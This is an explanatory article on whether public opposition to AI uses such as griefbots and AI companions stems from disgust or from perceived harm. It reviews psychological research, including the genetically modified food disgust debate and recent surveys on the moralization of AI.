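# Disgust and harm as separate drivers of public resistance to AI

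## What is a disgust objection to AI, and what is a harm objection?

Public resistance to artificial intelligence (AI) ranges from refusing to use a chatbot to campaigning for a ban on whole uses of the technology. Some of this resistance comes from expected harm, such as lost jobs or fraud, and some from a sense that the use itself is repellent, or wrong whatever its results. Psychologists have long studied this split in opposition to genetically modified food, and have recently begun to study it in opposition to AI.

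Suppose a widower talks every evening to a program that imitates his dead wife, which he built from her text messages and voice recordings. His neighbour thinks he should stop because he sees fewer friends than he did and may never accept that she is gone. His sister also thinks he should stop, but she does not expect the program to hurt him, and she admits that he sleeps better. The voice disgusts her, and she says it would even if he were doing well. If after a year he is cheerful and seeing his friends again, the neighbour has a reason to drop the objection, but the sister does not.

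The neighbour has a harm objection, which is opposition based on expected damage to someone. It should weaken if there turns out to be no damage. The sister has a disgust objection, which is opposition based on revulsion at a use of AI, whether or not the objector expects damage.

This widower is fictional, but real people do much the same. According to The Week's *AI griefbots create a computerized afterlife*, more than half a dozen platforms now sell such imitations, and their developers say they have millions of users. Robert Scott, of North Carolina, talks three or four times a week to AI characters that imitate three daughters he lost, CBS News reported. He knows they are not his daughters and says the conversations help somewhat. In the same story, which Fortune (2024) also carried, the sociologist Matthias Meitzler expected the technology to startle or even scare some people, while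 others would treat it as one more way to remember the dead, like visiting a grave.

### Disgust and its neighbours

Being scared is not the same as being disgusted, and the difference matters for what follows. Curtis, de Barra and Aunger (2011), in *Disgust as an adaptive system for disease avoidance behaviour*, list four marks of disgust:

- a facial expression that people recognize across cultures;
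- withdrawal, which includes shuddering and dropping the object;
- bodily changes such as lower blood pressure;
- unpleasant feelings, nausea among them.

The typical expression of disgust is a gaping mouth, a wrinkled nose and a raised upper lip. *No Way, That's Gross!*, a paper on insects and lab-grown meat as food, traces this expression to the physical rejection of something in the mouth.

People everywhere seem to find similar things disgusting. Curtis and colleagues list bodily wastes, spoiled food, dirty places, some animals, some sexual behaviour, and people who are sick, deformed or dead, as well as any object that has touched one of these. They argue that because people can't see germs, natural selection favoured those who avoided the usual carriers of infection and erred on the side of avoiding them too often.

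Psychologists commonly divide disgust into three domains. Pathogen disgust keeps people away from sources of disease, sexual disgust from partners and acts that would reduce their chances of having healthy descendants, and moral disgust from people who break social rules. A standard questionnaire, given to parents in *Children aged 5–13 years show adult-like disgust avoidance, but not proto-nausea* (Alladin, Berry and colleagues, 2024), has seven questions on each domain.

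The moral domain is the least certain of these. Tybur, Lieberman and colleagues (2013), in *Disgust*, found wide agreement that disgust evolved as a defense against disease, but no consensus on what it does when an act has nothing to do with disease. *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality* tests whether people who call an immoral act "disgusting" are using a figure of speech. Someone who calls an AI company disgusting may feel sick, or may just disapprove strongly.

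Fear is easy to confuse with disgust because both make people back away. Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017) tried to measure the two separately in *What lies beneath?*. They had 130 students rate seven unpleasant situations, such as shaking a stranger's sweaty hand. In one round, the students rated only how disgusting each situation was. In another, they gave separate ratings for nausea, gagging and loss of appetite, as well as for feeling "creeped out", wanting to run away and wanting to reprimand someone. Weeks later, the same students answered a survey, presented as unrelated, on modified food, nuclear power and stem cell research. Students who were easily creeped out were more likely to want these technologies restricted whatever their benefits, but a tendency to feel nausea did not predict this. When the researchers asked some of the students what "creeped out" meant, they described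 nervousness about a possible threat, not disgust.

The sample was small, the study did not concern AI, and other psychologists reject nausea and gagging as the test of disgust. Still, the result suggests that when people call robots and chatbots "creepy", as they readily do, they may be expressing fear of something uncertain rather than disgust. Researchers who study nearly human figures measure a similar feeling called eeriness, and whether it is a form of disgust is unresolved.

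Contempt is closer to disgust. *Disgust Processing and Potential Relationships with Behaviors in Autism* recounts the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's view that contempt is a kind of social disgust, with which people reject immoral conduct as the body rejects poison. But contempt involves looking down on somebody, and the sister could despise the firm that sold the program, or her brother for using it, without losing her appetite.

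Unnaturalness is the judgement that an act violates the natural order, whereas disgust is a feeling. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other. For example, a rotting carcass is disgusting but entirely natural, and few people recoil from a pacemaker, though few would call it natural.

### Who gets hurt, and what would settle it

Harm objections differ in who is supposed to suffer, and so in the evidence that would answer them.

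The neighbour fears for the user. Scientific American's *How AI Is Transforming the Grieving Process* raises the same worry, that a lifelike replica could make it too hard to let go. To test this, researchers would need to follow bereaved people with and without replicas for long enough to compare how the two groups fared. OrthoAtlanta's *AI Can Create 'Ghosts' Of Lost Loved Ones* (2026) describes a University of Colorado study in which every grieving participant who tried a "digital ghost" said they would do it again. Their answers don't settle the question, because people might want to repeat the experience either because it comforted them or because they could not let go. One of the researchers, who lost a sister in childhood, found the thought of an 11-year-old using such a program unsupervised very scary. Studies of adults would not show whether it harms children.

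Other harm objections concern people who never chose to use the system. The widower's young daughter, for example, may hear her mother's voice through a wall, and even a careful study of users would not include her.

Other harm objections concern damage to society. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 71% of American adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Employment figures are relevant to that fear, but they arrive only after firms have adopted the technology. An objection can therefore persist despite a good deal of reassuring evidence and still be a harm objection. The objector may think that the test was too short or covered the wrong people.

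### Objections from principle

Suppose the widower has a grown son who also wants the program switched off. The son isn't disgusted by it and thinks it does his father good, but he objects because his mother never agreed to it. This is a principled objection, which rests on grounds such as dignity, consent or authenticity and may ignore consequences without involving disgust. A letter in which the mother gave her permission might resolve the son's objection completely, but it wouldn't lessen the sister's disgust.

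Surveys can easily mix up the son and the sister, because researchers usually ask about consequences and not about people's reasons for objecting. They ask whether a practice should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". People who agree are called consequence-insensitive, meaning they say they would still oppose the practice if its risks were small and its benefits large. In the national samples surveyed for *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025), 93% of opponents of engineered food in France, 87% in Germany and 81% in the United States were consequence-insensitive.

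These opponents also showed other signs of a protected value (also called a sacred value), one that a person refuses to trade for any amount of another good. One sign is indifference to quantity, which means people consider a small violation as bad as a large one. Another is universalism, the belief that the act is wrong everywhere, whatever the local custom.

A rule-based objection does not require disgust. Many people would forbid the sale of votes even if buyer and seller both gained and the election came out the same, and they can hold that view without feeling nausea. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, found that most opponents of AI would not change their views if it proved beneficial. In a summary reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), the researchers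 conclude that someone who gives one reason after another, each of which fails under mild scrutiny, is probably feeling and not thinking. That may be true of some opponents, but someone who sincerely believes in consent would also report refusing to weigh benefits, so the refusal alone is not evidence of which kind of objection a person has. In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) accepts that a rule-based objection to AI could be reasonable, and then asks whether it is.

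Disgust may still lie behind many such answers. Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016) found that disgust predicted support for legal restrictions on modified food even after they accounted for people's views of risk and benefit. *No Absolutism Here* (2016), a reply to their paper, attributes that support to perceived harm instead.

### Four combinations and three cases

Revulsion and expected damage can occur together, apart or not at all. The table places four uses of AI as one onlooker might.

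| | Expected to do damage | Not expected to do damage |
|---|---|---|
| Repels | An app that makes fake nude pictures of schoolchildren | A replica of a dead wife that her husband uses in private |
| Does not repel | Hiring software that turns away qualified applicants | A filter that keeps spam out of an inbox |

The neighbour would fill in the table differently, moving the replica into the left-hand column and down a row. Principled objections can apply to any of the four, so they have no row or column of their own. Someone might object to the hiring software even if it chose well, because they think applicants deserve to have a person read their applications.

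The main cases are three uses of AI. Humanlike robots can unsettle people before the robots do anything, because people tend to like figures less when they look almost but not fully human, an effect researchers call the uncanny valley. AI companions are chatbots or robots that people use as friends or romantic partners, and they prompt both worry about lonely or young users and distaste for the relationship itself. Griefbots, or digital replicas of the dead, are AI systems that imitate a dead person in text, voice or video, as the widower's does.

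Each of these resembles an item on Curtis and colleagues' list: deformed bodies, sexual behaviour, the dead. But a chatbot carries no germs, so the resemblance is a reason to look for disgust but doesn't prove that it is there.

### What general polls leave out

More Americans are worried about AI than pleased with it. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021, and 9% were more excited than concerned, down from 18%. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys from 2026 that worded the question differently. The results varied a good deal with the wording, mainly because many people choose a middle answer when they can, but negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five.

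A poll of this kind measures how many people are uneasy, but not why. A clerk who expects to lose a job, a churchgoer who finds griefbots sickening, and the son who cares about consent will all tick "more concerned than excited".

Questions that name a harm are only a little better at revealing why people object to AI. In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of Americans concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A computer scientist at the university saw in the results "a clear theme about the fear of harm". But the results show that people share a worry once a pollster has raised it, not that they would accept AI if the worry went away. The eight in ten who want AI kept under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), might fear what it would do otherwise, or might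 think that some decisions belong to people however well a machine would make them. To find the motive, a researcher has to present a scenario without the harm, see whether people still object, and measure disgust separately.

### Why the difference matters

Companies and governments usually answer public worry with evidence of safety. That is the right reply to the neighbour, but it may not change the sister's mind, because disgust often persists even when people know a thing is harmless. *Identity Selection and the Social Construction of Birthdays* describes an experiment in which the psychologist Paul Rozin and colleagues stirred lemonade with a new, clean flyswatter. Most people then wanted the lemonade less, although none of them thought the flyswatter carried disease. Alladin and colleagues note that people avoid disgusting things even when they know they are fake.

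Learned disgust is also slow to fade. Bosman, Borg and de Jong (2016), in *Optimising Extinction of Conditioned Disgust*, describe laboratory work in which people learn to find a neutral item disgusting and still do after it has appeared many times without anything unpleasant. Bosman and colleagues suggest that looking harmless is weak evidence of safety when the danger would be invisible anyway.

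All of this evidence comes from food and bodily contact, and revulsion at a chatbot may behave differently. There are signs that it can soften. *AI Chatbots Let People Keep Dead Loved Ones Alive. Should They?* describes a man named Anthony whose family disliked his replica of a dead cousin but grew more accepting over time. Moral objections can sometimes be answered with argument, too. *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2019) reported that opposition to engineered food responds specifically to replies that address the moral complaint. A firm could publish ten years of reassuring health data on griefbots without answering the sister's objection or the son's question about whether anyone asked his mother.

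## Can disgust be told apart from perceived harm?

The widower's sister says she expects no harm from the replica of his wife. Psychologists disagree about whether such claims are accurate. Some think disgust alone can lead people to condemn an act. Others think people who condemn an act always see a victim in it, even if they struggle to name one. If the second group is right, the sister is objecting to harm without realizing it, and she might change her mind if good evidence convinced her that nobody gets hurt.

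### Purity, or a hidden victim

In 2001 the psychologist Jonathan Haidt proposed the social intuitionist model, in which people make moral judgements quickly, by intuition, and reason mostly afterwards to justify themselves to others. On this view, people often bring up harm only after they have made a judgement. Writing about sexual morality, Haidt and Hersh attributed people's judgements to "disgust and discomfort, which are later cloaked by harm-based rationalizations". Their critics Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein quote that line in *No Absolutism Here*.

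Haidt and others later developed moral foundations theory. They argue that people are prepared from birth to moralize several kinds of concern, usually listed as harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. They connect disgust with purity, which covers degradation, contamination and the violation of something sacred. The theory is looser than some critics suppose. A defence of it published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology quotes Haidt and Craig Joseph as insisting only that the moral mind is "partially structured in advance of experience".

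The purity scale in the usual questionnaire already includes questions about disgust, though, so a correlation between the scale and disgust proves little. One item, which Royzman and colleagues reprint, reads "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed." Another is about whether "someone did something disgusting" matters when judging right and wrong.

Better evidence comes from acts where concerns about purity and harm might lead to different judgements. Suicide plainly harms both the person who dies and their family. Yet Rottman, Kelemen and Young (2014) found that purity concerns were the main predictor of how wrong people judged it to be. Gray disputed their analysis. Rottman and colleagues conceded that harm sometimes predicted the judgements too, but stood by their conclusion.

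Rottman and Young (2019) compared how the amount and frequency of an act affect judgements of harm and impurity. Most people think a deep wound is worse than a scratch, and ten thefts worse than one. Judgements of sacrilege or deviant sex depend less on amount and frequency. If people judged impure acts wrong only because they saw them as harmful, both kinds of judgement should respond to these factors in the same way. A defender of the harm view could reply that people see about as much harm in a small sacrilege as in a large one.

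Someone who defends harm as the explanation for moral condemnation would probably hold Gray and Schein's theory of dyadic morality. In this theory, people condemn an act to the extent that they see an intentional agent damaging a vulnerable victim, and these two form the dyad, or pair. Haidt's supporters would also expect harm to explain the condemnation of murder and theft, but *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* points out that people who campaign against pornography, vaccination and even the Harry Potter books talk about harm too.

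Harm here means perceived harm, which need not be real, so people can see it where scientists see none. Gray and Schein's example is abortion, which one side sees as the removal of cells without a mind and the other as the murder of a baby. They complain that their opponents treat harm as a matter of fact, and so assume that anyone who still objects to something scientists have declared safe must have some other motive.

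They also have statistical evidence. According to SPSP's *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, people's ratings of how harmful and how impure an act is correlate at .87, where 1 would mean the two always rise and fall together. In *Harm Mediates the Disgust-Immorality Link*, Schein, Ritter and Gray report three studies in which perceived harm accounted for much of the connection between disgust and condemnation. In many cases it accounted for the whole connection, so among people who saw equal harm in an act, those who felt more disgust did not condemn it more harshly.

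In a 2023 review, *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, Gray and three colleagues counted about nine meanings of "purity" in the literature, from respecting God to not eating gross things. They argue that these meanings have little in common except that none obviously involves one person hurting another. They conclude that purity is too mixed a category to be a separate source of moral judgement or to have a special tie to disgust. They accept that people care about purity, but see it as a way of talking about harm.

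The standard complaint against the dyadic theory is that harm has become just as mixed a category. The defence that SPSP published accuses Gray of a "bait-and-switch", because his definition of harm includes personal, group, institutional and even spiritual offences. The complaint has some force. If an insult to the dead wife's memory counts as harm, then the sister's objection is about harm by definition, and it is hard to imagine a moral objection that isn't. A company deciding whether to publish safety data needs a narrower definition of harm.

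Gray has since given feelings a larger role. In *The Affective Harm Account (AHA) of Moral Judgment*, Gray, MacCormack and colleagues (2022) distinguish bodily arousal from the appraisal that something is disgusting, which a person can make calmly. They gave some participants propranolol, which dampens bodily arousal, and others a placebo. The drug did not directly change how wrong people judged acts to be. Appraisals of disgustingness still helped predict judgements of unusual purity violations, alongside perceived harm. So the sister might sincerely call the replica disgusting, and condemn it partly for that reason, while remaining physically calm.

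### Dumbfounded, or unconvinced

The best-known evidence that people condemn harmless acts is moral dumbfounding, in which someone goes on condemning an act after running out of reasons. Haidt and two colleagues described it in an unpublished paper in 2000. In the usual demonstration, an interviewer tells the story of Julie and Mark, an adult sister and brother who have sex while travelling abroad. They use contraception and come to no harm. Most people call it wrong. If they object that it could cause birth defects or lasting distress, the interviewer reminds them that the siblings used contraception and suffered no distress. Some eventually say that they can't explain why it is wrong but just know that it is. Haidt takes this to suggest that the reasons never produced the judgement.

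Royzman and two colleagues re-examined the story in 2015 and found a simpler explanation. Most participants did not believe the act was harmless. The interviewer had said it was, but people drew on what they knew about families and sex and still expected damage. They therefore had a reason for condemning the act, but the interviewer had disallowed it.

An act that did no harm may still have been likely to cause it. A drunk driver who gets home safely has hurt nobody, but most people would condemn the drive and could explain why. In later experiments with taboo stories, people judged an act more wrong the more likely they thought it was to cause harm. Drawing their attention to harm that could have happened, but didn't, also made their judgments harsher.

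This reply removes the main evidence that people condemn acts they see as harmless, but it doesn't prove that perceived harm drives the judgement. People who already find incest revolting may doubt that it was harmless because it revolts them. Surveys that ask people to imagine a perfectly safe AI system have the same problem. The sister could agree, for the sake of argument, that the replica does her brother good, while privately expecting it to end badly.

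### Making people feel disgusted

Experiments can test cause more directly. If disgust makes people condemn things, people who feel disgusted for an unrelated reason should judge more harshly than people who don't. Early experiments seemed to confirm this. In 2005 Wheatley and Haidt reported that people hypnotized to feel disgust at an ordinary word judged acts more harshly when the descriptions included that word.

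The effect has mostly disappeared in later research. Landy and Goodwin published a meta-analysis in 2015 that pooled more than fifty studies, including unpublished ones. On average, induced disgust made judgements harsher by only 0.11 standard deviations. After they corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, no effect remained. Royzman and colleagues point out that the meta-analysis also found the effect was close to zero when participants only imagined something disgusting, and no larger for purity violations than for violations of someone's rights. Johnson and colleagues published a large replication in 2016 and found no effect, even in the kinds of people theorists had expected to be most susceptible. A replication across several laboratories, which used an unpleasant taste to induce disgust, also found no effect.

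Opinions of technology seem equally hard to change this way. In an experiment with 600 Americans, some looked at disgusting pictures, such as vomit and wounds, some at frightening pictures, and some at pictures of cups and furniture. All then rated twenty biotechnologies, from vaccines to head transplants. The disgusting pictures slightly lowered approval of technologies already in use, by 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and had no significant effect on the rest. With that many comparisons, one small result could easily be due to chance.

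Piazza (2017) concludes that there is no robust evidence that disgust has a unique effect on moral judgement. That seems fair, but these experiments test only whether disgust at something like a wound affects people's judgement of an unrelated question. The sister is disgusted by the replica she objects to, so experiments that use photographs of vomit can't show whether her disgust matters.

Researchers have studied disgust sensitivity, or how easily a person feels disgust in general. People who score high on it tend to make harsher moral judgements. In *Re-evaluating moral disgust*, Landy and Piazza (2019) argue that sensitivity to many other feelings also predicts extreme judgements, including ones that have nothing to do with morality. The link with disgust may just reflect that some people give stronger answers to questionnaires, whatever the question.

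### Genetically modified food: the 2016 survey

The longest argument about disgust and technology is over how to measure disgust at genetically modified food. It began with Scott, Inbar and Rozin's *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (2016). They surveyed 1,022 Americans in the summer of 2013, matched to the population in age, gender and income. They kept the 859 who passed two attention checks.

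Scott and colleagues asked participants whether they agreed with four statements about "genetically engineering plants and animals". The first was "I do not oppose this." The others tested for consequence insensitivity, indifference to quantity and universalism. After the researchers dropped 56 people who contradicted themselves, 64% of the rest were opponents. Of the opponents, 71% were consequence-insensitive, and the researchers call them absolutists.

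Participants rated, from 1 to 9, how disgusted and how angry they felt at descriptions of people eating genetically modified tomatoes, apples, tuna and milk. Absolutists averaged 5.48 for disgust, other opponents 4.42 and supporters 2.62. Only disgust distinguished absolutists from other opponents. For a fishing method that kills dolphins, only anger did, which suggests that disgust doesn't accompany every strong moral objection. Absolutists also scored higher on a general 25-item questionnaire about disgust sensitivity.

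Scott and colleagues then asked how well disgust, perceived risk, perceived benefit and trust in institutions, entered together, predicted support for five restrictions, including compulsory labels and a ban on sales. With the other factors held fixed, a rise of one standard deviation in perceived risk went with a rise of .55 standard deviations in support. For disgust at the food, this standardized coefficient was .12. When disgust sensitivity replaced disgust at the food, the coefficients were .58 for perceived risk and .06 for disgust sensitivity.

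Among people who saw the same risk, the more disgusted ones wanted somewhat more regulation, but perceived risk mattered far more. Scott and colleagues think this comparison understates the role of disgust, since disgust may itself make the food seem risky. When their model included this indirect effect, the total effect of disgust rose to .34.

Participants' ratings of disgust may have also captured other feelings. In three of the four stories, participants were more disgusted when the eater did not know that the food was modified. Scott and colleagues suspect that people were reacting to deception by the sellers. A missing label does not make an apple more contaminated, so some participants were probably using the disgust scale to express disapproval. The survey's supplement, *Absolute Opposition to GM*, also shows that ratings of disgust and anger correlated at .91, with most people giving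 almost the same answer to both.

Gray and Schein reanalysed the data and replied in *No Absolutism Here*. Among absolutists, and controlling for anger, they found a coefficient of .56 for perceived risk and .08 for disgust, which was not statistically significant. By their calculation, perceived risk explained over 30 times as much of the variation in people's answers as disgust did. Perceived risk also predicted support for restrictions better among absolutists than among everyone else, even though absolutists claimed to ignore consequences.

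The figure of 30 is too high because it comes from squaring the coefficients, which exaggerates the gap between two factors when they overlap. Disgust and perceived risk correlated at .44 in this survey. In a whole-sample calculation that divides the overlap between them, perceived risk still explains much more of the variation (about 30%) than disgust does (about 8%).

Gray and Schein's better argument is an analogy. If people were asked whether governments should ban child prostitution no matter how great the benefits, nearly everyone would say yes. By the survey's test, they would count as indifferent to consequences, even though the harm to children is their whole reason for saying yes and they can't imagine the benefits. Gray and Schein add that they could not find one pamphlet, book or website that condemned genetically modified food while acknowledging its benefits.

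But people with a protected value can refuse to trade it away because its loss would be terrible. The absolutists in the survey believed that modified food was dangerous and also claimed that no benefit would change their minds, and the two are compatible. The survey can't show whether the fear or the disgust came first. Fear of cancer might have made modified food repulsive, or people who found it repulsive might have been quick to believe that it causes cancer.

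A small experiment by Scott and colleagues provides limited evidence of how firm such opposition is. They had 355 online workers rate ten arguments for modified food, including the prevention of blindness in poor countries. Of those who stated their position before reading the arguments, 35% were absolutists, compared with 29% of those who read the arguments first, a difference that could have been due to chance.

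### "Disgusting" or creepy

Royzman and colleagues followed with a 2017 study of students. They suspected that ordinary people use "disgusting" for almost anything they dislike. They also worried that participants in the earlier survey could have guessed the connection between disgust and modified food and tried to be consistent, because Scott and colleagues had asked about both in a single 15-minute session. Royzman and colleagues left three weeks between rounds of questions.

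In the last round, the students rated how strongly they agreed that each of the three technologies should be restricted, whatever its benefits and risks. The correlations below show how well each kind of reaction to the seven unpleasant situations predicted their answers.

| Reaction to the unpleasant situations | Restricting modified food | Restricting all three technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Rated them "disgusting" | .25 | .25 |
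| Nausea, gagging, loss of appetite | .03 | −.01 |
| Felt "creeped out" | .25 | .23 |
| Crawling skin, urge to shake something off | .18 | .15 |
| Disapproval of someone | −.04 | .01 |

The word "disgusting" predicted opposition about as well as it had in the national survey, even though nausea did not. Calling things disgusting correlated almost as strongly with feeling creeped out (.45) as with nausea (.50). Royzman and colleagues concluded that the general questionnaires had been measuring wariness of vague threats. If so, people may be easier to reassure than the talk of disgust implies. The researchers suggest explaining how genetic engineering works, so it seems less strange, instead of listing its benefits.

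These figures are rough because they come from only 130 students. The true correlation for nausea could plausibly be as high as .20, and the one for "disgusting" as low as .08, so the two might differ less than they seem to. "Restrictions" is also a milder word than the national survey's "prohibited", and a student who wanted only a label on the packet could have agreed. Some psychologists also see crawling skin as a form of disgust, and it did predict opposition to modified food on its own.

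That last point resembles the main objection in Inbar and Scott (2018), *People respond to GM food with disgust more than fear*. They argued that most theorists now see disgust as a defence against infection in general, whereas nausea and gagging protect only against things taken in by mouth. Only one of the seven situations that the students rated, mould on leftovers, involved eating. Inbar and Scott also doubted that "creeped out" meant fear. Royzman's team had asked students what the phrase meant in isolation, and it could mean something else to a person thinking about a cockroach. When Inbar and Scott reanalysed the students' ratings, the items did not group into the six separate reactions that Royzman's team had assumed.

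In one study, 1,559 people in the United States, Germany and France responded to two short stories, one about someone eating a modified apple and one about modified salmon. Participants picked the face that best matched their reaction. For the apple, 23% picked a disgusted face and 19% a fearful one, compared with 31% and 20% for the salmon. When they rated their reactions in words, disgust also scored higher than fear, but by half a point or less on a nine-point scale. Most people picked neither face for the apple, so they must have felt angry or had little reaction.

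Cusimano, Royzman and colleagues (2018), in *Measurement is the core disgust problem*, answered that nausea is what researchers look for when they need to tell disgust from anything else. Both sides cited the same sentence by Curtis and colleagues, which lists the four marks of disgust. Inbar and Scott had quoted the part about withdrawal, and Cusimano and colleagues pointed to the part about nausea. They also said their claim was that people who are easily creeped out are more likely to oppose modified food, not that people feel afraid when they think about it.

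Their main new evidence was an experiment in which 922 online workers thought about genetically engineering plants and animals for food. The researchers varied how participants could report their feelings. One group chose between "angry" and "disgusted", a second chose from twelve feelings, and a third wrote freely, as if in a diary.

| How people could answer | Absolutists reporting disgust | Everyone reporting disgust |
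|---|---|---|
| Two options | 73.3% | 62.2% |
| Twelve options | 6.7% | 2.8% |
| In their own words | 4.3% | 1.7% |

Even among people who did not oppose modified food, 54% chose "disgusted" when the only alternative was "angry". They can't all have been disgusted by food they didn't oppose. Given twelve options, absolutists mostly chose "suspicious" (27%), "worried" (22%) or "bothered" (16%). In the diary entries, 60% of absolutists wrote only about harm and risk.

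This is strong evidence against offering people two feelings and counting the answers, but weaker evidence that disgust was absent. The wording changed along with the number of options, because the list of twelve had "grossed out" in place of "disgusted". People also had to pick one feeling, so someone who was worried and slightly sickened would have picked "worried". Only 41 of the 288 diary writers mentioned any emotion, which may reflect how people write more than how they feel. And Cusimano and colleagues asked about genetic engineering in general, whereas Inbar and Scott had described someone eating the result, which is probably more disgusting.

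Measuring disgust physically would avoid the argument about words. One study recorded how much 73 people sweated when they saw disgusting pictures. Those who sweated most also saw more risk in modified food, but not in vaccines or stem cells. However, sweating did not predict whether people wanted labels or bans, and its link with perceived risk weakened after the researchers controlled for sex, politics and interest in science. Sweating is also not specific to disgust, since people sweat when they are frightened or angry.

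Both sides eventually accepted that people who call more things disgusting are somewhat more opposed to modified food, but they still disagreed about what those people feel. On the evidence so far, perceived harm predicts opposition several times better than disgust does, and much of what surveys record as disgust is probably unease or disapproval. It is still unclear whether a smaller part is real revulsion with its own effect on opposition.

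### What a convincing study of AI would need

These results don't carry over directly to AI, if only because AI isn't food, but researchers studying AI could easily make the same mistakes. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people like the sister object to digital replicas of the dead out of disgust.

The study would need separate items for nausea, a wish not to touch or be near the thing, unease, fear, anger and disapproval, as well as an option to report no feeling at all. Letting participants describe their reaction in their own words before they see any list would help. "Creepy" needs its own item because Royzman's team and Inbar's team disagreed about whether it belongs with fear or with disgust.

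The questionnaire on disgust sensitivity should not mention the technology. Asking people how disgusting they find a griefbot, a machine that speaks in a dead woman's voice, would predict opposition to griefbots almost automatically. Questions about mould and open sores avoid this problem, and Royzman and colleagues recommend asking them days or weeks apart from the questions about technology. They also cite Dan Kahan, who found that Americans worried about genetically modified food tended to worry about armed carjackings and children drowning in swimming pools. A study of AI should therefore measure general fearfulness too. If fearfulness predicts opposition to griefbots as strongly as disgust sensitivity does, then disgust has no special role in that opposition.

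Perceived harm needs its own measure, and a single question about "risk" is not enough. A woman whose brother uses an AI replica of a dead person, for example, may think it safe for him but bad for his daughter, or bad for a society in which nobody finishes grieving. Participants should rate how likely and how serious the harm is for each possible victim. Researchers should also decide in advance whether an affront to the dead counts as harm. Otherwise, those who attribute resistance to disgust and those who attribute it to perceived harm could each claim that the result supports them.

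The hardest requirement is to convincingly change how much harm people expect. Telling them to assume that griefbots are harmless repeats the mistake of the Julie and Mark story. It would be better to show some participants credible findings that users of a particular program were doing well a year later, show others credible findings that they were doing badly, and then ask everyone how much harm they expect. Researchers should not simply exclude participants who remain unconvinced, since they are likely to be the ones who disliked the program most to begin with.

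If the reassuring findings convince people and most of their opposition disappears, they were objecting to harm. If the opposition survives mainly in those who feel revulsion at the program, disgust is the better explanation. The case for disgust is stronger if a less lifelike version with the same results provokes less opposition. Opposition might also survive in people who feel no revulsion and expect no harm, such as the widower's son. The researcher would have to ask him about consent.

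## How much opposition would remain if AI worked well and did no damage?

If people objected to AI only because of harm, they would stop objecting to a system once they were sure it hurt nobody. Researchers can't easily make people sure of that, but they can ask them to imagine AI that works better or does more good, and see who still objects. Since 2025, three research teams have designed surveys of Americans that do this. In the results so far, Americans would let AI take over most occupations if it did the work better and more cheaply than people, but a minority oppose some uses of it regardless of the benefits. This doesn't necessarily mean that AI disgusts them, because people have other reasons to refuse.

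### Opponents who say nothing would change their minds

The psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues ran four studies for *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*. They looked for the same signs of a protected value in people's opinions of AI as in the surveys of modified food. Yoel Inbar, one of the colleagues, had also worked on those surveys.

The researchers began with 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Headlines about AI used moral language at least as much as headlines about vaccines and genetically modified organisms. Moral language surged after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E, according to an earlier version of the paper's abstract. The sharpest rise came within weeks of ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

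Headlines are better evidence about journalists than about their readers. Moral language can also express concern about harm. For example, a headline accusing a chatbot of endangering children uses moral language, but a parent who agrees with it is objecting to harm.

The headlines are also the team's main evidence that opinion has changed. Michael Inzlicht, another of the researchers, says in his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's essay *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026) that attitudes to AI have shifted from preferences to matters of good and evil. The team's surveys measure how many people hold moral views of AI, but not whether those people used to hold milder ones.

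In those surveys, representative samples of Americans gave their opinions of several uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Between 6% and 44% opposed each use. Most opponents were consequence-insensitive, and most also showed the other two signs of a protected value, indifference to quantity and universalism.

"Most opponents" may still be a small part of the public. If just over half of the opponents of a use of AI would object whatever its consequences, they make up about 3% of the public for the least opposed use and 22% for the most opposed. If nearly all of them would, the figures approach 6% and 44%. In the survey of genetically modified food by Scott and colleagues, 45% of the whole sample opposed it absolutely. Even the most opposed use of AI therefore seems to have had no more absolute opponents than genetically modified food had in 2013.

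An early version of the paper reports a separate result for AI companions, one of four uses of AI it covered. Most opponents of AI companions disregarded the risks and benefits, as did most opponents of AI art and legal AI. Opponents of the fourth use were more willing to weigh them. The result shows that many opponents of companions hold firm views, but it doesn't show what they dislike about companions.

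The researchers also tested whether people judge each use of AI on its merits. They used structural equation modelling, a statistical method that looks for hidden influences, called latent factors, behind a set of answers. A single factor explained the answers best, which means that people who object strongly to one use tend to object to the others too. The researchers interpret this factor as a general moral feeling about AI. If most people judged each use on its merits, the model would need a separate factor for each one, because someone who opposes AI art only because it copies painters' work has no particular reason to oppose a legal tool.

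Inzlicht goes further in the announcement of a talk, Heterodox Academy's *Can We Think Clearly About AI?* (2026). He argues that people resist very different uses of AI, and that "Pragmatic worry cannot explain that pattern." But some practical worries apply to every use. Someone who distrusts AI companies, or thinks all these systems make things up, has a practical reason to oppose AI art, AI lawyers and AI companions. Some people may also give stronger answers to any question, as Landy and Piazza suspected they do on disgust questionnaires.

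The particular use still matters, even though there is a single factor, because the factor describes which people object more than others, not how many people object. The most opposed use had about seven times as many opponents as the least opposed.

When moralizers explained their opposition, they typically gave practical reasons, as Haidt's social intuitionist model would predict. One 2025 draft cited the single factor as support for the idea that moral intuitions come first and guide later reasoning. The latest abstract doesn't claim this, and a survey that asks about feelings and reasons at the same time couldn't show which came first.

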